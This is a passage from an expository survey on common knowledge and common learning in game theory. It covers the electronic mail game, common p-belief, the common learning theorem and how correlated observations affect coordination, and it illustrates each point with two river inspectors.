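| Ben, with no message | No violation (10/11), or Ada's message got lost (1/11) | −19/11 |
| Ada, with no confirmation | Her message got lost (10/19), or Ben's confirmation did (9/19) | −11/19 |
| Ben, with one message | His confirmation got lost (10/19), or Ada's reply to it did (9/19) | −11/19 |
| Ada, with one confirmation | Her reply got lost (10/19), or Ben's next one did (9/19) | −11/19 |

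Holding back is always worth 0, so Ben holds back if he has received nothing. If Ada gets no confirmation, she thinks it more likely than not that Ben received nothing, so she holds back too. Ben then has the same reason to hold back after one message, and the same reasoning applies after any number of messages. After seventeen deliveries, the violation is mutual knowledge of order seventeen, but both inspectors still hold back, just as they would have if Ben had received nothing.

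A more reliable link does not help. If an inspector's last message got no reply, either the message or the reply was lost. The inspector always considers a lost message more likely, because the reply could be lost only if the message had arrived. The inspector therefore always puts the chance that the partner received the message below 1/2. With these payoffs, issuing the order is worthwhile only if the chance that the partner will also issue it is above 2/3.

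The stakes matter more. With the original payoffs from the sailboat game, where acting together gains $1,000 and acting alone costs $100, Ada could issue the order as soon as she saw the violation. She would think there was a 9/19 chance that Ben had received her message, so her expected gain would be about $421. Ben could issue the order when he received the message, knowing that Ada had issued it too.

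The automatic confirmations cause much of the difficulty. If Ada's computer sent one message and Ben's were not set to reply, she could be 90 percent sure that he had received it, and issuing the order would be worth 0.7 to her on average. Lederman credits Rubinstein with observing that a known limit on the number of messages makes coordination possible again. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) instead has a mediator inform both players in the same way, and finds that they can coordinate with only mutual knowledge if few enough messages fail. According to *Faulty Communication*, however, Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when message timing is more realistic, and it extends to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together.

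### Common knowledge between events

Halpern's later paper *A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains that a coordinated attack is impossible because it requires common knowledge, which certain kinds of messages cannot produce. Gonczarowski and Moses change the definition of common knowledge so that messages can produce it when timing is the only obstacle. Lederman denies that rational people always need common knowledge to coordinate.

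Gonczarowski and Moses find it paradoxical that uncertain timing rules out common knowledge, since people at the end of a video meeting can plainly act as if they had common knowledge of what was said at the start. Their definition is based on what each person knows when a particular event happens to them, rather than what everyone knows at one moment. For Ada's message, the events are Ada sending it and Ben receiving it.

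```
   K_A@send φ      Ada sends it at some time, and whenever she does, she knows φ
   K_B@receive φ   Ben receives it at some time, and whenever he does, he knows φ
   E φ             both of these
   C φ             E φ ∧ E E φ ∧ E E E φ ∧ …
```

When Ada sends the message, she knows that Ben will know, when he receives it, that she knew this when she sent it, and so on. Nobody has to wait ε for each level. Ada sends the message in every course of events along the chain drawn earlier, but she sends it later and later, so in some of them she has not sent it *by now*.

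Sending and receiving a message can create common knowledge even when they happen far apart in time. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that whatever a message reliably indicates becomes common knowledge between sending and receiving it if and only if the two events co-occur, meaning that in every possible history either both happen or neither does. For example, if a carrier pigeon always arrives but takes between seven and eight hours, the content of its note is common knowledge between the sender as she releases the bird and the recipient as it lands.

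In one example, two generals want to attack at sundown, and each must begin costly preparations at least an hour before. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary, who is sure to arrive but takes between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. Common knowledge in the ordinary sense cannot arise until sundown, when it is too late to prepare. But the first general can prepare when she sends the emissary, and the second when the emissary arrives. Suppose a failed attack would be infinitely bad. Then, for a large family of such games, the generals can reasonably plan to attack if and only if there is a pair of events like these, one for each general and each at least an hour before sundown, between which it is common knowledge that conditions will be good.

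The new definition agrees with the old one where knowledge does not change over time, and it preserves important consequences. For example, people who take turns announcing probabilities still reach agreement when their messages arrive at uncertain times. But common knowledge no longer arises for everyone at the same moment, and one has to specify the events between which it holds. It therefore cannot replace the ordinary kind when people must act at the same instant without a shared signal such as sundown. It also does not help when messages may get lost, because sending and receiving then do not co-occur. In the electronic mail game, the violation is not common knowledge under either definition. Gonczarowski and Moses consider this the right result, because the players do not behave as if they had common knowledge of it.

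### Is common knowledge needed at all?

Lederman thinks that acting in the electronic mail game can be rational and that the standard model wrongly rules this out. A general who had exchanged seventeen messages with his colleague and still did not attack would have trouble justifying his decision. He could reason that the other general has received several messages, that any sensible person would attack by then, and that he should therefore attack too. He can reason this way while knowing that they lack common knowledge. Lederman also points to experiments in which many people act after a few messages.

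The proof that the generals must not attack assumes that both are rational and that they have common belief in each other's rationality. Rationality here means that a general attacks only if he believes the other will. Lederman constructs a chain of worlds in which this common belief fails. In a world far along the chain, one general attacks without believing that the other will. At the near end, both generals are rational and attack, although they have no common belief that they will. Lengthening the chain can give them mutual belief in their rationality to any finite order, but never common belief.

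The same idea works in the electronic mail game. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Ada is the impatient type who issues the order after her first message, even if this is a bad bet for her, and a 40 percent chance that she waits for a confirmation. If Ben has received one message, his expected payoff from issuing the order is 7/19, so he should issue it. A more patient Ada who thinks Ben may hold this view can rationally issue the order after one confirmation, and a more patient Ben who is sure he is dealing with this Ada can do so after two messages. If these patient types meet, each is certain that the other is rational. They still coordinate, because at least one of them is not certain that the other is certain of this.

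Lederman's reply keeps the ordinary account of rational choice and the ordinary definition of common knowledge, but drops the assumption that rational people have common knowledge of one another's rationality. He regards that assumption as a simplification, like treating a planet as a point in physics. Without it, the theory no longer makes definite predictions, because whether Ada and Ben issue the order depends on what each suspects about the other, and the theory does not determine what they should suspect.

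The reply also does not help inspectors who follow the strict rule. Lederman's chain includes a world in which one general attacks alone. The strict rule forbids this, so the earlier proof that Ada and Ben act only with common knowledge still applies.

Lederman separates common knowledge from the informal idea of public information, such as what a speaker has just announced to a whole room. He argues that people may respond to information being public without having the endless levels of knowledge that the formal definition of common knowledge requires. In *Uncommon Knowledge*, he goes further and argues that people never have common knowledge or anything close to it, even about an object they are looking at together. The logician Richmond Thomason considers this argument a more sophisticated form of an old sceptical objection, and thinks it calls for a philosophical answer rather than a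 technical one.

Lederman suggests that people coordinate by relying on what others have done in similar situations, rather than on common knowledge. If inspectors in Ada and Ben's office have always issued the order after one acknowledged message, Ada has good reason to expect that Ben will do so this time. That may be enough for her to act if a mistake would do little harm, but Ben might still hold back despite that record.

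## Can many noisy private observations come close to common knowledge?

Ada and Ben never got beyond first-order mutual knowledge of the violation by watching the river for oil slicks, because a possibility that Ada can't rule out prevents her from knowing, even if its chance is one in a billion. If they only need to be nearly certain about the site and about each other's beliefs, a few days at the river can be enough.

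### Common p-belief

An agent p-believes a fact if she gives it probability at least p. The fact is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end. Monderer and Samet (1989) developed this notion as a substitute for common knowledge in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. Morris (1999) shows in *Approximate common knowledge revisited* that common 1-belief is the same as common knowledge if every world has positive probability.

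Monderer and Samet also showed how to avoid checking the endless list. They call an event p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone p-believes that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident event has happened and everyone p-believes the fact whenever that event happens.

```
   B^p F              everyone gives F probability at least p
   C^p v              B^p v ∧ B^p B^p v ∧ B^p B^p B^p v ∧ …
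   F is p-evident     wherever F is true, B^p F is true
   C^p v at world w   some p-evident F is true at w, and B^p v is true wherever F is
```

Suppose a violation has probability 1/2. If there is one, the days are independent, and on each day both inspectors see a slick with probability 3/8, neither does with probability 3/8, only Ada does with probability 1/8, and only Ben does with probability 1/8. As before, only a violation produces slicks.

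Let F be the event that there is a violation and each inspector has seen at least one slick in ten days. If F happens, Ada knows *v* and knows that she has seen a slick. On a day when she sees one, the chance that Ben does not is 1/4, and on a day when she sees none, it is 3/4. She has seen at least one, so the chance that Ben has seen none in ten days is at most 1/4 × (3/4)⁹, or about 1.9 percent. Ben can reason in the same way about Ada. F is therefore 0.98-evident, and whenever it happens, *v* is common 0.98-belief, which covers every order of belief. If there is a violation, F happens with probability 99.8 percent.

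The word "everyone" in the definition matters more than it does for knowledge. Morris gives an example with six equally likely worlds, which we can apply to the inspectors. There is a violation at worlds 1, 2 and 3. Ada's cells are {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}, Ben's are {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6}, and the actual world is 3. With p equal to 0.6, Ada p-believes *v*, p-believes that Ben p-believes it, p-believes that he p-believes that she does, and so on forever. The same is true starting with Ben. Yet *v* is not common 0.6-belief. Both inspectors p-believe *v* at worlds 1 and 3, but only at world 3 do both p-believe that they both p-believe it, and Ben gives world 3 a probability of 1/3, which is below 0.6.

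This gap cannot arise with knowledge, because someone who knows two facts also knows that both are true. But someone who assigns each of two facts a probability of 0.6 may assign a much lower probability to both being true. Morris shows that alternating chains of belief can hold at p = 0.999 almost all the time even though the fact is never common 0.501-belief. His construction uses about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ worlds, which he describes as a very loose upper bound on the number needed.

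### Acting on near-certainty

In the electronic mail game, an inspector should issue the stop order only if the probability that there is a violation *and* the partner also issues the order is at least 2/3. So whenever there is a violation and both issue the order, each assigns that event a probability of at least 2/3. The event is then 2/3-evident, and *v* is common 2/3-belief. This is the earlier argument about joint action and common knowledge, with a probability of at least 2/3 in place of certainty. It also explains the game's outcome, because *v* never becomes common p-belief there for any p of 1/2 or more.

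Common p-belief is also enough for many joint actions. Monderer and Samet's general result concerns strict equilibria, combinations of actions from which any player would lose by deviating alone. The lecture slides *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) present a version of it. In this version, the players of a game with a strict equilibrium are no longer certain that they are playing that game. If it is very likely to be common p-belief that they are, with p close to 1, then the game with uncertainty has an equilibrium in which they very probably play the strict equilibrium's actions. This probability approaches 1 as p and the probability of common p-belief both approach 1.

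The reason is that in a strict equilibrium, Ada would lose by deviating if she were sure that Ben would play his part, so she would still lose by deviating if she were nearly sure. The theorem guarantees only that such an equilibrium exists, not that the players will choose it.

At the river, suppose acting together gains each inspector $100 and acting alone costs $1,000, so Ada should act only if she is more than 10/11 (about 91 percent) sure that Ben will too. They agree that each will issue the order on the fifth day if they have seen a slick by then. An inspector who has seen one can be at least 92 percent sure that the other has too, so both can safely follow the plan. Four days would be too few, because that minimum would be only 89 percent.

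Agreement between opinions also weakens gradually. By Aumann's theorem, two people who share a prior must assign an event the same probability if their probabilities are common knowledge. If the probabilities are only common p-belief, Monderer and Samet proved that they differ by at most 2(1 − p). Morris credits Neeman with improving this bound to 1 − p. With p equal to 0.98, Neeman's bound limits the disagreement to two percentage points.

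### The common learning theorem

So far, one slick has been enough to prove a violation. Now suppose passing boats also leave slicks. Each inspector sees a slick on half the days if the site has broken the rule, with the same joint probabilities as before, and on a fifth of the days if it has not. A single slick no longer proves a violation, but each inspector can eventually tell from how often slicks appear whether there was one.

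Cripps, Ely and colleagues (2008), in *Common Learning*, prove that if each agent learns the true state of the world individually, the agents also commonly learn it. This means that for every p below 1, the probability that the true state is common p-belief approaches 1 as the signals accumulate. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible states and that each agent receives one of finitely many signals in each period. Given the true state, each period's signals are drawn from the same distribution, independently of earlier periods. Within a period, the agents' signals may depend on each other in any way.

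An early draft of *Common Learning* (Cripps, Ely and colleagues, 2006) explains two easy cases. The first is when all the signals are public. Agents who start with the same prior then always hold the same beliefs, and this is common knowledge. The second is when Ada's signals are independent of Ben's once the state is fixed. If there is a violation, then after enough days each inspector is very likely to be confident of it. Suppose Ada gives *v* a probability of at least 0.9 and, if *v* is true, gives a probability of at least 0.9 to Ben's being that confident too. She then gives a probability of at least 0.81 to *v* being true and Ben being that confident. Her own signals don't change the probability she gives to Ben's confidence if *v* is true, because they carry no further information about his signals.

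When signals are correlated, Ada's signals carry information about Ben's. This usually helps her, but if she sees an unusually large number of slicks, she will overestimate how many Ben has seen. The main part of the proof shows that such errors do not spread.

### Why the proof works

Suppose there is a violation and Ada has seen a slick on 60 percent of the days, instead of the expected 50 percent. Given a violation, Ben sees a slick on 3/4 of the days when she does and on 1/4 of the days when she does not. She therefore forecasts that Ben has seen one on 3/4 × 60 + 1/4 × 40 = 55 percent of the days. She can also forecast what Ben would forecast for her.

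| Quantity | Share of days with a slick | Distance from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| What Ada has seen | 60% | 10 points |
| Her forecast of what Ben has seen | 55% | 5 points |
| Her forecast of his forecast for her | 52.5% | 2.5 points |
| Her forecast of his forecast of her forecast for him | 51.25% | 1.25 points |

Each forecast is half as far from 50 percent as the one before. A contraction is a rule that always brings results closer together by at least a fixed proportion.

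Let F be the event that there is a violation and each inspector has seen slicks on between 40 and 60 percent of the days. To show that *v* is common p-belief, we need F to be likely when there is a violation, to make both inspectors confident of *v*, and to be p-evident.

By the law of large numbers, F becomes almost certain if there is a violation. Frequencies in this range also make the inspectors confident that there is a violation. Even 40 slicks in 100 days favor a violation over boats alone by more than 4,000 to 1.

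p-evidence is hardest to establish when Ada is at the edge of the range, with 60 percent. Her forecast for Ben is then 55 percent, so he is in the range unless his frequency is more than 5 points above her forecast or more than 15 below it. Given a violation and everything Ada has seen, Ben's observations on different days are still independent, so large errors in her forecast become rare as the days accumulate. The chance that he is outside the range is about 1 in 10 after 100 days and less than 1 in 5,000 after 1,000 days. The 2006 draft proves that a single bound of this kind holds for all of Ada's possible histories, which is necessary because p-evidence has to hold wherever F does.

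This step would fail without the contraction. If Ada's forecast for Ben were also 60 percent, he would be outside the range about half the time, however long they watched. Widening the range would not help, because the same problem would occur at the new edge.

With more than two kinds of signal, the proof represents the forecasts as a Markov chain, a random process whose next value depends only on its current one. The chain starts from one of Ada's signals, draws a signal that Ben might receive with it, and then draws a signal that Ada might receive with his. Each pair of draws corresponds to Ada's forecast of Ben's forecast of her signal frequencies. The effect of the starting signal gradually disappears, and the chain's long-run frequencies are the ones Ada would expect in the true state. Her successive forecasts therefore approach those frequencies.

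The contraction may take several steps. If two of Ada's signals never occur with the same signal of Ben's, the first forecast may be no closer than her own frequencies. In that case, the 2006 proof defines F by conditions on several successive forecasts and uses the contraction to show that the next forecast automatically meets its condition.

The chain may also be unable to get from some signals to others, in which case the signals fall into separate classes. In the true state, Ada receives a signal from a class exactly when Ben receives one from the matching class, so they cannot be mistaken about each other's classes. The argument then applies within each class. In the extreme case, the signals always match, each class contains only one signal, and there is nothing left to forecast.

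Cripps (2024), in *Common Identification and Common Learning*, simplifies the proof by assuming that any signal of one agent can occur with any signal of another. The forecasts then shrink at the first step, and a range like the one above is enough. A forecast always covers less than the full range, which leaves room for error.

### Infinitely many signals and a noisy clock

Cripps and colleagues show that common learning can fail if there are infinitely many possible signals, even when signals are independent across periods. Their counterexample builds on the electronic mail game, in which there is no limit to how many messages an inspector may count. An inspector who counts an unusually high number expects the other's count to differ by at most one, so forecasts return towards normal counts only a little at a time. For any number of steps, some counts are so high that the forecasts remain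 far from normal.

The 2006 draft describes a failure that needs only two signals per period, but the process that generates them has infinitely many states and depends on the past. In most periods a message gets through and the agents' beliefs are almost common knowledge. But with probability 1, a message eventually gets lost again, and their beliefs are then far from common knowledge.

A much simpler dependence on the past is also enough. *Common Learning with Intertemporal Dependence* (Cripps, Ely and colleagues, 2011) uses a process with only four hidden states. To retell the example, suppose Ada and Ben each have a water monitor that shows "warming up" until it starts. One starts exactly a day before the other. On each day when both are still warming up, there is a 1 in 10 chance that Ada's starts first on the next day, a 1 in 10 chance that Ben's does, and an 8 in 10 chance that neither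 does. Once a monitor has started, it shows a high or low reading every day, and both inspectors eventually learn from the proportion of high readings whether there is a violation.

Suppose Ada's monitor started on day 10. Ben's started on day 9 or day 11, and Ada gives day 11 a probability of 4/9. If Ben's did start on day 11, he gives a probability of 4/9 to Ada's starting on day 12, and so on up to the present.

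```
   Ada started on day 10  →  Ben on day 11  →  Ada on day 12  →  …  →  not started yet
                         4/9               4/9              4/9
```

If p is above 5/9, each of these steps is too likely to ignore, so a p-evident event that includes one starting day must also include the next. This continues until the event includes a case in which one inspector's monitor has not started. That inspector has learned nothing about the site and still gives a violation a probability of 1/2. So *v* is never common p-belief for any such p, even years after both monitors have started. Later readings make Ada more certain about the site, but they contain no information about which monitor started first.

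The result still holds if any combination of signals has a small chance of appearing on the monitors each day. Cripps and colleagues point out that a special case, where a single reading reveals the truth, is essentially a clock example from Halpern and Moses. The obstacle is the same as with a message that arrives either immediately or after ε seconds.

The 2011 paper also shows that, under some further conditions, a public signal that repeatedly reveals the hidden state is enough to restore common learning. For example, if the monitors restarted from time to time in full view of both inspectors, each restart would begin a new block of readings whose length was common knowledge. Uncertainty about who had started first would then not carry over from one block to the next. The paper gives other conditions that need no public signal. The simplest is that the frequencies of signals differ enough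 between the possible states of the world.

### A message that prevents common learning

More information can reduce common p-belief. In another of Morris's examples, a number 0, 1, 2 and so on is chosen at random, with each number slightly less likely than the one before. To apply this to the inspectors, suppose the number has a 1 percent chance of being 0, and there is a violation unless it is 0. If Ada and Ben learn nothing, *v* is common 0.99-belief. Now suppose Ada learns which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on contains the number, while Ben learns which of {0, 1}, {2, 3} and so on contains it. Each thinks the lower number in their pair is more likely, and a chain of such beliefs leads down to 0, so the violation is never common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more.

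*Communication, Timing, and Common Learning* (Steiner and Stewart, 2010) shows that a single message can have the same effect. In its example, retold here, Ben can see from the start whether there is a violation. Ada gives a violation a probability of 1/2 until she finds out, and she has a 1 in 10 chance of finding out each day. If they never communicate, they commonly learn *v*. After 50 days the chance that Ada has found out is over 99 percent, and both know this.

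Now suppose that Ada sends Ben an undated message as soon as she finds out. The message is certain to arrive, and it is equally likely to take one day or two. Ben learns nothing new about the site from it. Suppose she sends it on day 10 and it arrives on day 12.

```
   sent day 10,    ---Ben---  sent day 11,    ---Ada---  sent day 11,    ---Ben---  sent day 12,    ---Ada--- ...
   arrives day 12             arrives day 12             arrives day 13             arrives day 13
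```

Ben assigns a probability of 9/19 to the message having left only the day before it arrived. Ada always assigns a probability of 1/2 to it having taken two days. The chain therefore leads to later and later messages, and eventually to the case where Ben has received nothing yet. In that case, he thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that Ada still has not found out. So *v* never becomes common p-belief for any p above 10/19 (about 53 percent).

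When Ben expected no message, he also did not know when Ada found out, but he could be confident that she had by now. Once he expects a message, its absence is evidence that she has not. Steiner and Stewart stress that this expectation can prevent common learning whether or not the message is ever sent. No version of the common learning theorem covers this case, because a message that arrives today depends on what the sender learned earlier.

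Surprisingly, undated messages prevent common learning only if they tend to arrive quickly. Suppose a message on its way has a fixed chance of arriving each day. If this chance is higher than Ada's daily chance of finding out, common learning fails. If it is equal or lower, common learning survives, because after a long silence Ben concludes that Ada has probably found out and the message is late. For the same reason, it survives if messages may get lost for good. Lost messages were the obstacle in the electronic mail game, but there Ben could learn about the violation only through them.

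Ada can often solve the problem by dating her message. If no messages get lost and the inspectors exchange a fixed number of them, dated messages preserve common learning however the delays are distributed. An endless exchange of confirmations can still prevent common learning, even if each message contains everything its sender knows. This happens if communication is fast in Steiner and Stewart's sense but very long delays are likely enough that an unconfirmed message may well still be on its way.

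### When observers cannot identify the state

The common learning theorem assumes that each agent would eventually learn the true state on its own. Cripps (2024) asks what agents commonly learn when some of them cannot do this. His example has four states, which we can treat as four possible conditions of the site.

| State | Days on which Ada sees a slick | Days on which Ben sees a slick |
|---|---|---|
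| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 3/5 |

Ada sees slicks equally often in states 1 and 2, so she can never tell them apart. Ben has the same problem with states 1 and 3. In the long run, Ada's information therefore sorts the states into the cells {1, 2}, {3} and {4}, and Ben's sorts them into {1, 3}, {2} and {4}. Merging the cells that overlap, as in Aumann's test for common knowledge, gives the blocks {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Cripps proves that the agents commonly learn which block contains the true state but do not commonly learn any fact that is true in only part of a block.

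Suppose the site is breaking the rule in states 1 and 2 but not in 3 and 4, and the true state is 2. Ada learns that the state is 1 or 2, and Ben learns that it is 2, so both become almost certain of the violation.

```
   state 2 (v)   ---Ada---   state 1 (v)   ---Ben---   state 3 (no v)
```

But Ada cannot rule out state 1, and in state 1 Ben could not rule out state 3. If the states are equally likely at the start, she will always consider states 1 and 2 equally likely. This is the two-step chain from the example with the blind, and it remains however many observations they make.

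The proof must hold even though Ada never knows which distribution her signals come from, so Cripps assumes that in every state, any signal of one agent can occur with any signal of another. If Ada sees slicks slightly more often than expected, her forecast for Ben differs from the expected frequencies by half as much as her own observations do in state 1, and by a third as much in state 2. Her forecast is closer to the expected frequencies than her observations are in both states, so she does not need to know which state she is in.

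### Why the logical answer differs

In the logical analysis of the river, the chain from "both saw a slick" to "no violation" matters as long as it exists, and repetition never removes it. In a probabilistic analysis, the likelihood of each step also matters. After one day on which she sees a slick, Ada assigns a probability of 1/4 to Ben having seen none. After ten days, that probability is below 2 percent.

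Even if we replace knowledge with probability, repeated observations may not bring people closer to common knowledge. Suppose Ada thinks there is a 9 in 10 chance that Ben's blind is up, and the blind stays in the same position all month. She may see a violation every day, but she learns nothing more about the blind. So *v* can be common 0.9-belief on the first day and still not be common p-belief for any higher p on the thirtieth.

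Suppose instead that the blind is up or down at random each day, with the same chances and independently of the other days. The chance that it has been down for all thirty days is 1 in 10³⁰, so *v* comes extremely close to common knowledge. Common learning depends on the blind's position being drawn anew each day. The day a monitor starts and the day a message is sent are more like the fixed blind, because what Ada and Ben see later does not settle their doubts about those days.

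Even with a new chance every day, Ada cannot completely rule out that the blind has been down every time. The inspectors' original rule requires p to be exactly 1, but p stays below 1 after any finite number of days.

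## How many observations are needed, and does it help if observers see the same things?

The common learning theorem guarantees that Ada and Ben will eventually come close to common knowledge of a violation, but it doesn't specify how long they must watch. It holds however strongly their observations are correlated, so it can't help them choose between watching the same spot and watching different ones. In the long run, how quickly they get there depends only on the inspector who finds a violation harder to detect. Over a limited number of rounds, more overlap between what they see can slow them down.

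### The weakest observer sets the pace

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Learning Efficiency of Multiagent Information Structures*, find that agents approach common knowledge at the same rate as they individually become sure of the facts. An earlier version, *Learning Efficiency of Multi-Agent Information Structures* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2022), states the result for any fixed p below 1. If there is a violation, then after t days:

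```
   probability that v is common p-belief   =   1 − e^(−λt + o(t))
```

The term o(t) grows more slowly than t, so λ determines the long-run rate. The probability that both inspectors merely p-believe *v* has the same form with the same λ, although the o(t) term may differ.

To find λ, one measures how hard it is for each agent to tell the true state from each of the others, and takes the hardest case. The measure is the Chernoff distance. For an observation with two outcomes, such as a slick or no slick, it is defined in two steps:

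```
   KL(x, a)  =  x ln(x/a) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − a))
   d(a, b)   =  the smallest value, over all x, of the larger of KL(x, a) and KL(x, b)
```

KL(x, a) measures how poorly a daily slick probability of a fits a record with slicks on a share x of the days. The larger it is, the faster the probability of such a record falls as the number of days grows. The Chernoff distance d(a, b) is the value of KL(x, a) at the share x where KL(x, a) = KL(x, b). When d(a, b) is small, misleading records are common.

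At the river with passing boats, each inspector sees a slick on half the days if there is a violation and on a fifth if there is not. The two explanations fit equally badly when slicks appear on 33.9 percent of the days, which gives a Chernoff distance of about 0.053. In the long run, the chance that *v* is not yet common p-belief therefore halves about every 13 days. The exact number of days the inspectors need also depends on the o(t) term, which varies with p and with how likely they initially thought a violation was.

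Suppose Ben's window has a worse view, and he sees slicks on 40 percent of days if there is a violation and still on 20 percent if there is not. His Chernoff distance is then about 0.025, and this becomes λ for both inspectors, even if Ada gets a better window.

### Why correlation drops out of the long-run rate

Common p-belief requires each inspector to be confident about the other as well as about the site. This added requirement need not make it slower to reach than individual confidence, because Frick and colleagues show that doubts about the other inspector disappear at least as fast as doubts about the site.

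Their key lemma concerns the forecasts from the proof of common learning. When Ada uses her record to forecast Ben's, the forecast is never more unusual, as measured by KL, than her record. Suppose there is a violation but Ada has seen slicks on only 34 percent of the days, just enough to favor a violation over boats alone. With the correlation assumed earlier, she forecasts 42 percent for Ben. Her record has a KL of about 0.053, and her forecast has a KL of about 0.013. So if her record is good enough to convince her of the violation in the long run, she can expect Ben's to convince him too.

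The proof therefore needs only the event that both records stay in the range where they favor a violation. A suitable range runs from just above 34 percent to just below 66 percent. The earlier range of 40 to 60 percent was enough to prove common learning, but the chance of leaving it falls at a rate of only 0.020. Frick and colleagues note that the original proof has the same limitation, because its events become certain more slowly than common learning occurs.

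Correlation affects how far Ada's forecast moves back towards 50 percent, but not how often her own record misleads her.

### Inspections with misses but no false alarms

Awaya and Krishna (2025), in *Commonality of information and commonality of beliefs*, ask what happens after a finite number of rounds. In their example, two investors each learn about a project whose prospects are good or bad. The same probabilities apply if Ada and Ben inspect a site that has a violation with probability 1/2. If there is a violation, each inspector misses it with probability 1/5 in each round. Neither inspector ever sees a violation that isn't there, so a single sighting proves *v*.

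The inspectors' results in a round may be independent or correlated. Their individual accuracy is the same in both cases.

| What happens in a round if there is a violation | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Both see it | 16/25 | 18/25 |
| Only Ada sees it | 4/25 | 2/25 |
| Only Ben sees it | 4/25 | 2/25 |
| Both miss it | 1/25 | 3/25 |

Suppose Ada sees the violation in one of two rounds and misses it in the other. She knows *v*, but Ben may have missed it both times. If their results are independent, the chance of this is 1/5 × 1/5, or 1/25, so she thinks the probability that he saw it at least once is 24/25.

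If their results are correlated, the chance that Ben missed it in the round when she saw it falls to 1/10, but the chance that he missed it in the round when she missed it rises to 3/5. The chance that he missed it both times is therefore 3/50, so she assigns a probability of only 47/50 to his having seen it at least once. With correlation, her sighting raises this probability and her miss lowers it, and the miss has the greater effect.

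With more rounds, an inspector who has a single sighting has more misses to weigh against it. Awaya and Krishna state the figures for two rounds. The other rows below come from extending the same calculation. For five rounds, the figures include 1 − 0.2⁵ and 1 − 0.1 × 0.6⁴.

| Rounds | Her confidence that Ben has seen it, if independent | If correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 96% | 94% |
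| 3 | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 99.968% | 98.704% |

Correlation helps after one round, because an inspector who knows of the violation has no misses. But after five rounds, her remaining doubt is about forty times as large with correlated results as with independent ones.

### How one inspector's doubt spreads

An inspector with only one sighting is the least confident of those who know of the violation. As in the electronic mail game, the possibility of such doubt can stop the others from acting too, even when no inspector has only one sighting.

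Suppose that issuing the stop order costs an inspector 0.95, and that she gains 1 if there is a violation and both inspectors issue the order. She should issue it only if she is at least 95 percent sure of success. After two rounds with correlated results, the possibilities drop out one at a time:

- An inspector with no sightings gives a violation a probability of 1/26, so she holds back.
- An inspector with one sighting needs her partner to have at least one. She gives this a probability of 94 percent, so she holds back.
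- An inspector with two sightings now needs her partner to have two as well. She gives this a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, so she holds back.

Neither inspector ever issues the order, even if both have seen the violation twice. With independent results, an inspector who has seen the violation once is 96 percent sure that her partner has seen it too, so there is an equilibrium in which every inspector who has seen it issues the order.

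The same thing can happen after five rounds if the order requires 99 percent confidence. The next table extends the calculation for correlated results.

| Ada's sightings in five rounds | Her confidence that Ben has at least one | Her confidence that he has at least as many as she does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 99.96% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 77.3% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 59.0% |

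With five sightings, Ada is almost certain that Ben knows of the violation. But an inspector with one sighting holds back, so one with two sightings needs a partner with at least two, and by the same reasoning Ada needs Ben to have at least five. Her confidence that he has enough, shown in the last column, falls as her sightings increase, because each one raises the number he needs by one, and he may have missed the violation in that round. Awaya and Krishna prove that this confidence never increases with the number of sightings, for any number of rounds and observers, provided that each observation has only two possible outcomes and the rounds are independent.

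Whether *v* can become common p-belief therefore depends on q, the confidence of an inspector with a single sighting that everyone else has seen the violation. If p is at most q, *v* is common p-belief whenever every inspector has at least one sighting, once there have been enough rounds that an inspector with no sightings would give a violation a probability below p. If p is above q, *v* is never common p-belief after that many rounds.

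Awaya and Krishna prove that greater correlation, unless it is perfect, always lowers q once there are enough rounds. For two inspectors, this happens when

```
   (factor by which correlation raises the chance that both miss)^(T − 1)
        >   factor by which it lowers the chance that only one particular inspector sees it
```

where T is the number of rounds. In the example, correlation triples the first chance and halves the second, so two rounds are enough.

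The result also extends to inspections with false alarms, provided that one sighting still makes a violation likely enough. In the second example, a violation has probability 3/4, and each inspector sees one with probability 0.8 if it is there and 0.085 if it is not. Working out the limits for two rounds gives about 84.9 percent with independent results and 83.5 percent with correlated ones.

### Seeing almost the same thing

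Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026), in *Similarity of Information in Games*, attribute the effect to the difference between a single round and a whole record. They call information more similar if each agent, whatever she has seen, thinks it more likely that another agent saw exactly the same thing, and no more likely that he saw any particular different thing. They prove that, for a standard class of two-action games, this kind of similarity is exactly what makes it easier for everyone to follow the same strategy.

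The correlated inspections are more similar in this sense within each round, but not over two rounds. If Ada has a sighting followed by a miss, correlation raises the chance that Ben has the same record from 16 to 54 percent. But it also raises the chance that he has two misses from 4 to 6 percent, and that possibility makes her hold back.

If the inspectors always had identical results, and both knew this, a single sighting would make *v* common knowledge. But over many rounds, results that are almost always identical can help less than independent ones. Suppose each inspector still misses a violation a fifth of the time, but their results differ in only 1 round in 500. After four rounds, q is about 99.88 percent, compared with 99.84 percent for independent results. After ten rounds, it is still about 99.88 percent, while independent results give 99.99999 percent. Further rounds barely raise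 q for an inspector with one sighting, because whenever she misses the violation, Ben almost certainly misses it too.

A similar problem can arise when many observers pool most of their information. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) studies an infinite network in which each agent receives one independent signal about the state and sees the signals of everyone within r steps. An agent wants to act only if the state is favorable and all her immediate neighbors act.

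Suppose inspectors are spaced along a river, and each sees the signals within r positions of her own. If r is 10, each sees 21 signals and shares all but one of them with the inspector next to her. Yet if acting requires enough confidence, nobody acts in any equilibrium, however large r is. An inspector whose signals only just justify acting must worry about the one signal that her neighbor sees and she does not. Increasing r never makes that signal more predictable, and the worry spreads from neighbor to neighbor along the river.

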